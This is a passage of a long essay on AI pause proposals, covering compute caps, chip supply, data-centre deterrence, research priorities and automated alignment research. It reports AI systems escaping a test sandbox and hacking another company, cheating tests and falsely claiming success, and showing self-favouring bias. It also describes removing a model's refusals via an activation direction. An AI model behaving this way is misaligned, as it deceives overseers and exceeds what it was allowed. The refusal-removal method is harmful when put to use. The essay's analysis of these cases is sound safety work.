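How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought observes that a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk for someone who thinks one is 99% likely to kill everyone. It could add much more for someone who expects a gradual transition with a 10% risk, because the overhang could cause an explosion that would otherwise never have happened.

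### Lowering the cap

The obvious way to offset better algorithms is to lower the compute cap as they improve. If they became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by a third annually.

The MIRI draft's cap would then take a little more than 11 years to fall into the range that the draft leaves unmonitored. After 20 years the cap would be about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 running at half speed can perform in three and a half days. By then, enforcing the cap would mean monitoring individual chips, which is close to the surveillance of home computers that Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

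Some advocates would rather set the limits by breakout time, an idea from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the limits would keep a capable, well-funded team at least two or three years away from dangerous systems. Regulators could lower the caps on chip holdings and training, and if an important algorithm leaked, they could order the strongest permitted models deleted. This is a sensible aim, but breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. A model that is halfway to dangerous may speed up the rest of the work, which half the uranium for a bomb doesn't do.

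Each year, a falling cap would also take away permitted models that people had come to rely on, because of a discovery they never heard about. Legislatures find it much easier to leave a cap unchanged than to keep lowering it.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, leaving most questions about the aftermath for later. The supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Governments could buy out the companies and pay generously for chips that people hand in. They might also have to monitor the specialists who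 could start again elsewhere.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement would also destroy the equipment that makes the EUV machines and disperse the engineers, so that the know-how disappears. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to revive the pause.

With no rebuilding delay, the calculation above gives a 20% chance that a race stays off for 30 years. If rebuilding takes 10 years, the pause itself has to last only 20 years, and the chance rises to 32%. If rebuilding takes 20 years, the chance is 50%.

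The estimate of 10 to 20 years is more believable as the time needed to regain today's hardware than as the time before AI could become dangerous again. According to Slow Boring, ASML spent 17 years and $9 billion developing EUV technology. Copying a machine is easier than inventing it, which is why the commenter wants the teams dispersed. But China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has made AI chips without EUV machines. Those chips are worse, but by year 15 of a pause, algorithms might have improved enough to build dangerous AI with them.

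The most obvious objection to the plan is its cost. Krueger replies that consumers would mainly give up AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately. This understates the cost, since the same factories supply chips for phones, laboratories and ordinary servers, and most of the companies that would be shut down are in the United States or allied countries. Krueger acknowledges that the plan also works less well the longer people wait, because chips and chipmaking skill keep spreading.

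In a world with very few chips, a secret hoard also becomes more valuable. AI Futures Project answered the commenter with a 2040 scenario in which talks about restarting AI have dragged on for years while a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs (the processors that run AI) approaches the automation of AI research. In Plan A, a hoard that size would hardly matter. The commenter replied that most GPUs fail after about five years and the project could not replace them. The commenter also gave spies a better than 70% chance of finding the project, and argued that even a clever AI could do little without a robot industry. All of these are guesses. The point about replacement seems the strongest, since *We need a hardware moratorium now* is surely right that a chip factory is hard to hide.

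A milder version would stop the building of new chips and factories but leave existing ones alone. Forethought leans towards combining this with slow software progress. Governments can allow more chips later if this proves a mistake, but after ten years of building, nobody will want to destroy what they have built. The drawback is that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. Software progress may also favour small models that reason in strings of numbers, which are harder for people to check than large models that reason in readable text.

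### Data centres as hostages

Plan A allows chip production to continue but tries to make the chips useless in a race. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only as long as the other side kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. If the Americans cheated, China would stop the messages and destroy the data centres, and the Americans could do the same to China. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival, but each could blow up its own before the rival seized them, so neither should gain by attacking. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

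The scheme depends on someone noticing a violation and acting within days, before an intelligence explosion is over. Forethought doubts that anyone would notice in time, and doubts even more that anyone would act. China would refrain from destroying American data centres for fear of losing its own, just as nuclear powers refrain from striking each other for fear of retaliation.

China would also lose more than the United States. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If only the reserves survived, the United States would have 80% and China 8%. Factories and robots could quickly rebuild the data centres, so they would have to be destroyed too, and they make up most of the physical economy. Even a government that had sworn ten years earlier to do this would probably find a reason to wait.

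Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically, but then a faulty sensor could wreck much of the world economy without anyone approving it. Friedman worries about false alarms even with people in charge, and thinks each side would be tempted to seize or destroy valuable, exposed sites before the other does. Canada and Mongolia might also decline to host the targets.

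Any lasting pause needs a falling cap, and halting chip production would make the cap far easier to enforce. The hostage scheme would require governments to do the hardest thing at the worst moment, and it makes sense only if the extra compute is necessary for making AI safe.

### The day a pause breaks

Suppose an agreement collapses in its seventh year, after an election. This is much less dangerous if the world has few AI chips and everyone knows where they are, because a race then starts slowly and both sides can see it start.

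The next most useful thing would be delay. Friedman recommends notice periods for withdrawal, outside bodies to settle disputes, and national laws that can survive a change of government. If such laws still bind American companies after the treaty lapses, a race need not start immediately. Countries could also prepare a smaller agreement as a fallback. Rivals who can no longer agree to stop training might still keep their direct line for AI incidents open, or agree not to let AI systems build their successors unsupervised.

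Companies that start racing will use whatever safety methods they can adopt in a week. Lifland's main argument for Plan A is that if it collapses after three years, people will at least have had three years of work from better AI systems, while a freeze will have yielded much less. A freeze could narrow that gap if researchers publish as they go and keep tested tools ready for the largest models. Plan A would also stock the reserves with models that are safer but less efficient, and with chips that can run only those models.

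How long the pause is likely to last affects which projects to start on the first day. Under the middle set of odds, a 5-year project has about a 5 in 8 chance of finishing before the pause breaks, a 15-year project 2 in 5, and a 30-year project 1 in 5. The longer projects may still be the most valuable, but they should produce something usable along the way.

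## Which projects gain value when advanced AI is delayed?

A delay gives people longer to use what a project produces. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and a project takes 15 years to produce its first useful results. Superintelligence would arrive before those results and could probably do the work faster. If a pause moves superintelligence to 30 years away, people get 15 years of use from the same project before superintelligence arrives.

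Nobody can count on all 30 years, so each useful year needs weighting by the chance that the pause lasts that long. The table does this for a pause planned to last 30 years, using the middle set of breakdown odds from the previous section:

| Lead time | Useful years if the pause lasts 30 years | Chance the pause still holds when results arrive | Expected useful years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 | 83% | 11.6 |
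| 5 years | 25 | 63% | 9.4 |
| 10 years | 20 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 15 years | 15 | 40% | 4.4 |
| 20 years | 10 | 32% | 2.6 |
| 25 years | 5 | 26% | 1.1 |

The last column is the sum of the chances that the pause still holds in each year from the first results to year 30. For the 15-year project, that chance falls from 40% to 20% and averages a little under 30%, so the sum over the 15 remaining years is 4.4.

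If superintelligence were certain to arrive in five years, the two-year project would have three useful years and the others none. So the pause adds most to the five-year project, which goes from zero to 9.4 expected useful years. A 15-year project also gains, but it has to do more than twice as much good per year to be equally worth starting.

These figures are based on the pessimistic assumption that superintelligence arrives the day the agreement breaks down. If developers needed another three years after that to build it, the five-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 63% to 83%.

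Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applies a simpler version of the method to his own work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and sees a 20% chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. That is a small discount, since a person's best project is often several times as good as their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He wasn't assuming a pause, and his forecast for transformative AI is very wide, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

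### What the useful years are for

The right measure for projects that help people during the pause is how many years they are expected to be useful. A treatment for a common disease does good every year that doctors use it, so an early treatment is worth more than a late one. The same is true of some of the social reforms that Krueger suggests in *What happens after we stop AI*, such as a right to reach a human being when dealing with a large company, or payment for people whose data AI companies use.

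A project meant to make the restart go better only has to be ready when AI development resumes. Finishing ten years early adds little, so the project's value depends mainly on the chance that the pause still holds when the results arrive. For example, a five-year medical project scores 9.4 in expected useful years, against 7.7 for a 20-year alignment programme that would be three times as valuable if it worked. The alignment programme ranks higher if both are instead judged by their chance of being ready in time, because three times its 32% chance is more than the medical project's 63%.

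Other results keep their value whether the pause ends early, late or never. One example is recording a language before its last speakers die, since even a superintelligence could not recover a language that nobody recorded. Many impressive achievements lose much of their lasting value if an AI could easily match them soon afterwards, such as a mathematical proof that takes people 20 years but would take an AI an afternoon. People who care mostly about lasting value still have a reason to fund safety work, because none of these results will be much use to anyone if restarting AI development kills everybody.

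Some projects do good in more than one way. Better medicine helps patients and, in Bostrom's model, also makes a longer pause worthwhile.

People who want to improve the restart can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by stopping a few people from seizing power. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of work. The value of a better future has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose this chance is 50% when the pause begins and safety research raises it to 90%. The expected gain from a reform that would make the future 10% better rises from 5% to 9%. But a project that removes a tenth of the remaining takeover risk, which would have cut it by five percentage points at the start, now cuts it by only one. As safety research succeeds, money should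 therefore move towards improving what comes afterwards.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion for the case where AI takes longer to build. It favours work on reducing takeover risk if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, and work on the quality of the future if it is further off. One of its reasons doesn't apply to a pause. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, later progress will probably be slow too, and institutions will have time to react. But a pause that leaves a large overhang could be followed by very fast progress.

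### Unfinished work

So far, we have treated an interrupted project as worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagrees, arguing that AI systems could continue research that people had to abandon, and would do it better if people had already worked out which questions to ask. Suppose a 15-year project has a 40% chance of finishing and would keep a third of its value if the pause ended first. Its expected value is then 60% of its full value, compared with 40% if an interrupted project is worth nothing.

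One-third may be too high. One reader replied that short timelines still make long-range research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into safety work on existing systems. Another objected that the AI systems meant to finish the research would not be trustworthy. That is a serious problem for unfinished alignment research, since its purpose was to make them trustworthy. The argument works much better for data. A third reader applied it to research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades. An AI could analyse old blood samples in new ways, but only if someone had collected them.

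A related discount applies to work that AI might do later anyway. *Which questions can't we punt* estimates that a 50% chance of this roughly halves the value of doing the work now. A pause removes the discount for questions that people must answer before restarting AI development, because no stronger AI will be available to answer them. The discount still applies to questions that can wait until after the restart.

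### Time for what?

Sceptics of a pause ask what the extra time is for. Unless supporters can name the work that has to be finished before AI becomes dangerous, nobody can judge whether slowing AI is better than speeding up that work.

Suppose a project would take 15 years at its current pace and dangerous AI would take five. The project will finish first if people make it more than three times as fast or slow AI development to less than a third of its current speed. Which is easier depends on what limits the project. If it is short of staff, money can speed it up. But money can't shorten the roughly 20 years a child takes to grow up, or a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

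Some work has to happen in sequence, so it has to start early. Ord calls this "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. A delay is especially valuable for such work because money can't replace the extra time. Ord weighs this against "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing far in advance what will be useful. Detailed rules for a restart, for example, might be better left until people know what kind of AI they would be restarting.

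*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* answers the sceptics with a specific project that a delay would help, human intelligence enhancement. It argues that if alignment is too hard for people as they are but enhanced people could solve it, then producing them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

If a pause stopped AI completely, any useful project that kept making progress would eventually finish. A leaky pause still leaves a deadline. Suppose that when the pause is signed, the largest legal training run is a hundred times too small to be dangerous, and that regulators never lower the compute cap. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the gap closes in about 11 years, before a 15-year project can finish. If they improve 1.2-fold a year, it closes in about 25 years, and the project finishes about a decade before the deadline.

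A pause can also slow useful work such as alignment research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander agrees with Bostrom that alignment researchers do better with more advanced AI to experiment on. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. So "alignment research" is an incomplete answer to the sceptics, who can fairly ask which parts of it would keep progressing without stronger AI, and for how long.

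### Protection before danger

A pause delays a dangerous technology. Differential technological development, an idea Bostrom promoted in *Superintelligence*, means also speeding up the technologies that protect against the danger, so that they arrive first. If someone could engineer a pandemic in year 8 and good defences arrive only in year 12, the world is exposed for four years. People can close that gap by delaying the ability to engineer pandemics or by developing the defences sooner.

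Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, propose advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones as a principle for funding research and regulating technology. They think it may be especially useful for synthetic biology and AI. As a precedent, they cite low-emission energy, which governments have promoted to reduce the damage from fossil fuels. Clean energy replaces the harmful technology. Other protective technologies make the dangerous one safer, as alignment research is meant to do, or limit the damage, as vaccines do.

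Dangers other than AI can change which projects should come first in a pause. Biotechnology would keep advancing, and defences against engineered pandemics have to be ready before the pandemics start. Delaying superintelligence by 30 years wouldn't move that deadline much, so some of the most urgent projects at the start of a pause may have nothing to do with AI.

The main difficulty is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies are protective. A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and research into how an AI model works may show someone how to build a more capable one. Giving defenders a tool first is sometimes enough to make it protective. If the makers of widely used software get a flaw-finding tool a year before everyone else, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them. But a discovery that makes AI cheaper to train stays dangerous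 no matter when people release it.

### Science with the AI that remains

Scher and colleagues would permit existing systems and small new models, which allow more science than it may seem. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed fewer than 10²² operations in that time, so under their draft anyone could train a similar model without approval.

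General-purpose models are less predictable tools. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a hacking test used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Defenders could use the same skill to find flaws in their own systems if they could contain the model while it searched.

Kokotajlo also described an experiment from the same summer in which Claude, Anthropic's model, advised people choosing between two jobs. It recommended the better-paid job more often when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and it tended to find papers that supported its advice. The effect was small, but scientists who relied on a frozen model to search the literature might have to work around such biases for decades.

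Kokotajlo thinks today's AI models would change far more than science, even without further progress. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he guessed that if AI progress stopped completely today, the next 20 years would still look "extremely cyberpunk" and bring a revolution comparable in size to the internet. He reasons that companies have barely begun to explore what existing models can do, or what software and businesses they could build around them. He assumes that people would still be allowed to build data centres to run the models. They could not keep doing so for long if the freeze also stopped chip production.

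The claim has some historical support. American factories did not get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Still, the claim is a guess about how many of a model's weaknesses better software can make up for. If a model makes subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice, companies may never trust it with some jobs, no matter how long they have had it.

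If Kokotajlo is right, some lead times would shrink. If AI cut a ten-year drug project to eight years, the project's expected useful years would rise from 6.6 to 7.7. Most of the time saved would come from the search for promising compounds, since AI couldn't make patients respond faster in a trial. Mathematics and programming should speed up more than philosophy or long-term strategy, where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. People may have to do most of the work in philosophy and strategy themselves, so it should start early.

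A transformation on that scale would also cause problems that need attention during the pause, including job losses and fraud. Projects that address these problems have short lead times and help people alive now, but they would compete for money with preparations for the restart.

### What loses value

Work aimed at AI arriving within a few years loses the most value. Forethought thinks that investing in today's leading AI companies and making detailed plans based on current ready-made safety techniques are most useful if AI comes soon. If AI comes later, Forethought expects more value from recruiting students, supporting politicians in junior offices who may rise to senior ones, and building up AI safety research in China.

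Long delays favour recruitment because growth compounds. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At 10%, a group becomes 1.6 times as large in five years and 6.7 times as large in 20. At 25%, it would become 87 times as large in 20 years, but few movements keep growing that fast for two decades.

Emergency plans should not disappear entirely, since the pause could break early. A small team could keep them current.

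Funders could neglect those plans even if they all ranked projects correctly. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes how this happens today. Each funder pays for only the few projects at the top of the list, so when everyone expects AI soon, a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten gets nothing. During a pause, the same habit could send all the money to long projects. Funders could avoid this by agreeing in advance what share goes to short, medium and long projects.

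The lead times below are rough guesses at how long each kind of work would take to first produce something useful, and many could be wrong by a factor of two. The last three rows list work that loses value in a freeze.

| Field | Lead time | Main benefit | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security with existing AI | Up to 3 years | Help during the pause; safer restart | Attackers use the same tools |
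| Legal protections for people affected by AI | 1–5 years | Help during the pause | Rules written for today's AI fit later systems badly |
| Recording languages and preserving species | 1–10 years | Lasting value | It takes money from more urgent work |
| Research into how existing AI models work | 2–10 years | Safer restart | The methods fail on later models and give false confidence |
| Defences against pandemics | 3–10 years | Help during the pause; lasting value | The research helps someone cause a pandemic |
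| Training researchers and officials | 5–15 years | Safer restart | Some of them join secret AI projects |
| Better institutions and moral philosophy | 5–30 years | Help during the pause; safer restart | One group makes its own values permanent |
| New medicines and research on ageing | 10–20 years | Help during the pause; lasting data | Longer-lived rulers keep power for longer |
| Alignment theory | 10–30 years | Safer restart | Discoveries make powerful AI easier to build |
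| Human intelligence enhancement | 20–40 years | Safer restart | Enhanced people build dangerous AI sooner |
| Emergency plans for AI within a few years | Under 1 year | Safer restart if the pause breaks early | People trust plans that are out of date |
| Safety experiments that need stronger AI | Cannot start during a freeze | Safer restart | Researchers press for exceptions to the compute cap |
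| Investing in leading AI companies to fund safety work | Up to 5 years | Money for other projects | Investors lobby to end the pause |

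## Can alignment be solved while AI development is stopped?

Under a freeze, alignment researchers would keep every AI model that exists on the day of the agreement but get no stronger ones. They could study the internals of those models, test training methods on small ones, and work on theory. People who prefer a managed slowdown doubt this would be enough, because they think researchers would be studying the wrong systems with too little help from AI.

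### What researchers could do under a freeze

Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does. As a model reads text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers called an activation. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in 13 open chat models, refusing a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in this space of numbers. They located it by subtraction:

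refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that controls whether the models refuse requests. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. Such work needs only existing models and modest hardware, so it could continue throughout a freeze. But refusal is visible from outside, while alignment researchers most want to find aims that a model is hiding, and nobody knows whether those take such a simple form. People can also misuse the discovery to remove refusals from open models.

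Researchers can also test training methods with little compute, because fine-tuning a model (giving it some further training) takes far less than building one from scratch. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to correct safety failures, with very little human help. The agent made models less prone to political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would be the obstacle, because regulators would have to decide which new training methods count as safety work.

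Theoretical work may need no computers. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement names a few theorists he trusts and thinks compute will be useless to them for decades to come. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, is a recent example of work that needed no experiments. It explains how many sound studies can together lead to a wrong verdict on whether a model is safe.

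Some invented numbers show how. Suppose researchers begin by thinking a model is as likely as not to be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden aim. They run ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming is now

(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

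But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if so a scheming model passes everything. The chance is then

(0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9%

Researchers who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90, even if they made no mistakes in any individual test. Bowkis and colleagues think nobody yet has a satisfactory way to correct for this.

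### Why better AI might help

One of Plan A's authors asks readers to imagine a long slowdown that began before the transformer was invented. Safety researchers would have spent it studying systems that hardly anyone uses now, and would have had to discard most of their results. Research on today's models could also become obsolete. Bowkis and colleagues share part of this worry. Researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, and those systems are often easy to catch misbehaving because they state their intentions as they reason.

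The same Plan A author guesses that avoiding the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. If that is right, a 30-year freeze is very unlikely to be long enough unless something speeds up the work. If AI made research 100 times as fast, five years would produce as much as 500 years at human speed. Plan A therefore lets capabilities rise until AI matches the top human experts, in the mid-2030s, and then holds them there while AI systems work on alignment. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines these systems doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work.

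These AI systems might themselves be misaligned, so Plan A would run them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The guarded systems would first help make AI honest enough to trust with the rest of the research.

One reason to slow down late, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, is that more capable AI can do more to speed up safety research. The roadmap was written for one company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, which has to ration its time much more tightly than the parties to a treaty would. It also says the benefit is limited, because human understanding is likely to become the bottleneck once AI can automate safety research. People would then have to hold the AI back until they could check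 its results. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise recommends handing the work over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. So the argument for better AI supports developing it until it can automate safety research, but not much further.

### Safety effort and safety tax

Plan A argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much "safety effort" it yields, meaning useful safety research by people and AI together. Five years of research on the right kind of system with capable AI assistants might yield more than ten years without them.

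The size of the "safety tax" that developers can bear also matters. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting people to bear the tax and doing research that reduces it.

Suppose a model that reasons in readable text needs three times as much compute as an equally capable model that reasons in strings of numbers. In a race, a company that chose the readable model for safety's sake would fall behind. If an agreement bans unreadable reasoning, every company loses the same efficiency and can make up for it with more chips. This is one reason data centre construction continues under Plan A despite the overhang.

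During a freeze, nobody may build a stronger model, with or without readable reasoning, so developers won't need the extra compute for readable reasoning until the restart. Researchers could use the time to reduce that extra compute. If they got it down from three times the compute of a model without readable reasoning to 1.2 times, developers would have much less to gain by cheating later.

The same author has estimated the chance of a great future in three cases:

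| Case | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown, run well and along the lines of Plan A | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh compute caps and no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These figures are personal judgements based on the author's view that alignment is very hard but solvable, and that a well-run slowdown would produce far more safety effort and let developers sacrifice much more for safety. The crude slowdown does worse because its regulators can't tell safety research from other AI research, so they hold back both.

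The 95% figure also seems to depend on the agreement lasting all ten years, which Plan A gives a 50% chance. If a breakdown left the world with the same 20% chance of a great future as never slowing down, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%. Kokotajlo is gloomier than his co-author. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse.

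None of the three estimates is for a long freeze, so the table doesn't show whether a 30-year freeze that allowed for safety research would do better or worse than the crude slowdown.

### An experiment with automated researchers

The most direct evidence on whether AI can do alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which also makes the AI model that played the researcher. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public tests can measure:

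| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
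| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read about each other's attempts. Each picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five tests. The rules forbade training on test data or on answers from stronger models, and disqualified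 any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method closes none of the gap on one of the tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. An agent therefore gained little by doing very well on one test and neglecting the others.

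The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. With few exceptions, they also persisted when another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversation. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues had found two years earlier.

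Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had 2.5 years' experience in AI safety on average, to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

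The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people had one try and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. In a fairer comparison, 30 further runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, trying many ideas seems to matter more than starting with a good one.

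The biggest limit is that someone must already know how to measure the failure. The paper's first release had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized". Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when an AI works alone for days, and an agent could test far fewer fixes for those. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but more determined cheating might have gone undetected.

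Researchers could run searches like the one in this experiment throughout a freeze, because Claude Opus 4.8 already exists and the MIRI draft would let people go on using it. By a rough calculation, the 150 or so training runs for one failure would together use less compute than the draft allows anyone to use freely in a single run. People who favour a slowdown can cite the experiment as proof that AI can do alignment research, but the case for stronger AI would have to rest on problems that today's AI can't handle.

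In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans to restart development with each generation of AI helping to align the next. But the two models were very close in ability, and the unfinished Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training.

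### The case for stopping at today's AI

Many supporters of a freeze think the parts of alignment research that AI is good at are not the parts holding the field back. They say the field lacks concepts more than it lacks experiments. Bowkis and colleagues describe a class of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes wrong in consistent ways. One example is deciding whether a result from a weak model is evidence about a strong one. Another is combining a hundred studies into a single verdict on safety.

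AI might do these tasks worse than people, and its mistakes might be harder to spot. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain are the ones judges tend to miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots. AI can make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to check for, such as revealing a test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Bowkis and colleagues cite recent figures on honesty. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

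In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. With superintelligence, an error might be discovered only when it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues want research that would make automated work trustworthy, not a freeze, and they accept that human research contains errors too. Today's AI may also be able to do more than rework old ideas. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy were versions of one published approach. But when the agents had to be original, an AI judge rated their winning methods as more novel than the human ideas. In the conversation tests, the novel method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy, but it is still far from a new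 theory of alignment.

Every step up in capability brings some danger. Under Plan A, dozens of companies might train stronger models for years, and each would have to apply the best safety methods every time. If the world took 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A freeze only postpones these steps, but research during the freeze could make them safer. If it cut the risk to 0.2% a step, the total would be about 4%.

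A managed slowdown needs a verdict on safety before each step, and Bowkis and colleagues consider reaching such a verdict an unsolved problem. A freeze has a simpler rule and would not need a verdict until the restart, but its regulators would still have to make some fine judgements about which alignment research to allow.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about how hard alignment is. One reader told AI Futures Project that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Plan A is more hopeful, though one of its authors conceded that Plan S, their outline of a near-total halt, "might even be better than Plan A". Nobody can measure how hard an unsolved problem is, but researchers could answer some narrower questions with models that already exist.

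Researchers could test how well safety methods transfer to newer models. A team could develop a method on models from 2023, predict how it will work on those from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and check. If such predictions usually came true, work done during a freeze would be more likely to remain useful afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested transfer across less than a fivefold increase in model size. Even a much better record of transfer wouldn't guarantee that a method works on a new architecture.

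They could also measure whether AI is getting better at conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and documents from a finished research project, then comparing how it continues the work with what people achieved. The project has to be recent enough that the agent has never seen the outcome. Repeating this with several generations of models would show how quickly they are improving. Rapid improvement would favour a managed slowdown, because each increase in capability would produce a lot of useful research. If newer models wrote much better code but showed hardly any more judgement, a freeze would give up little of that research.

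Another of their proposals would test reviewers by having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI help, try to find them. If the second team misses many of the errors, stronger AI might just produce more research that nobody should rely on.

Early in a freeze, researchers could also measure their progress by training hidden aims into test models and seeing whether colleagues can find them using interpretability alone. If colleagues succeeded more often each year, that would be a reason to continue. Five years without improvement would suggest that researchers needed different models or different methods.

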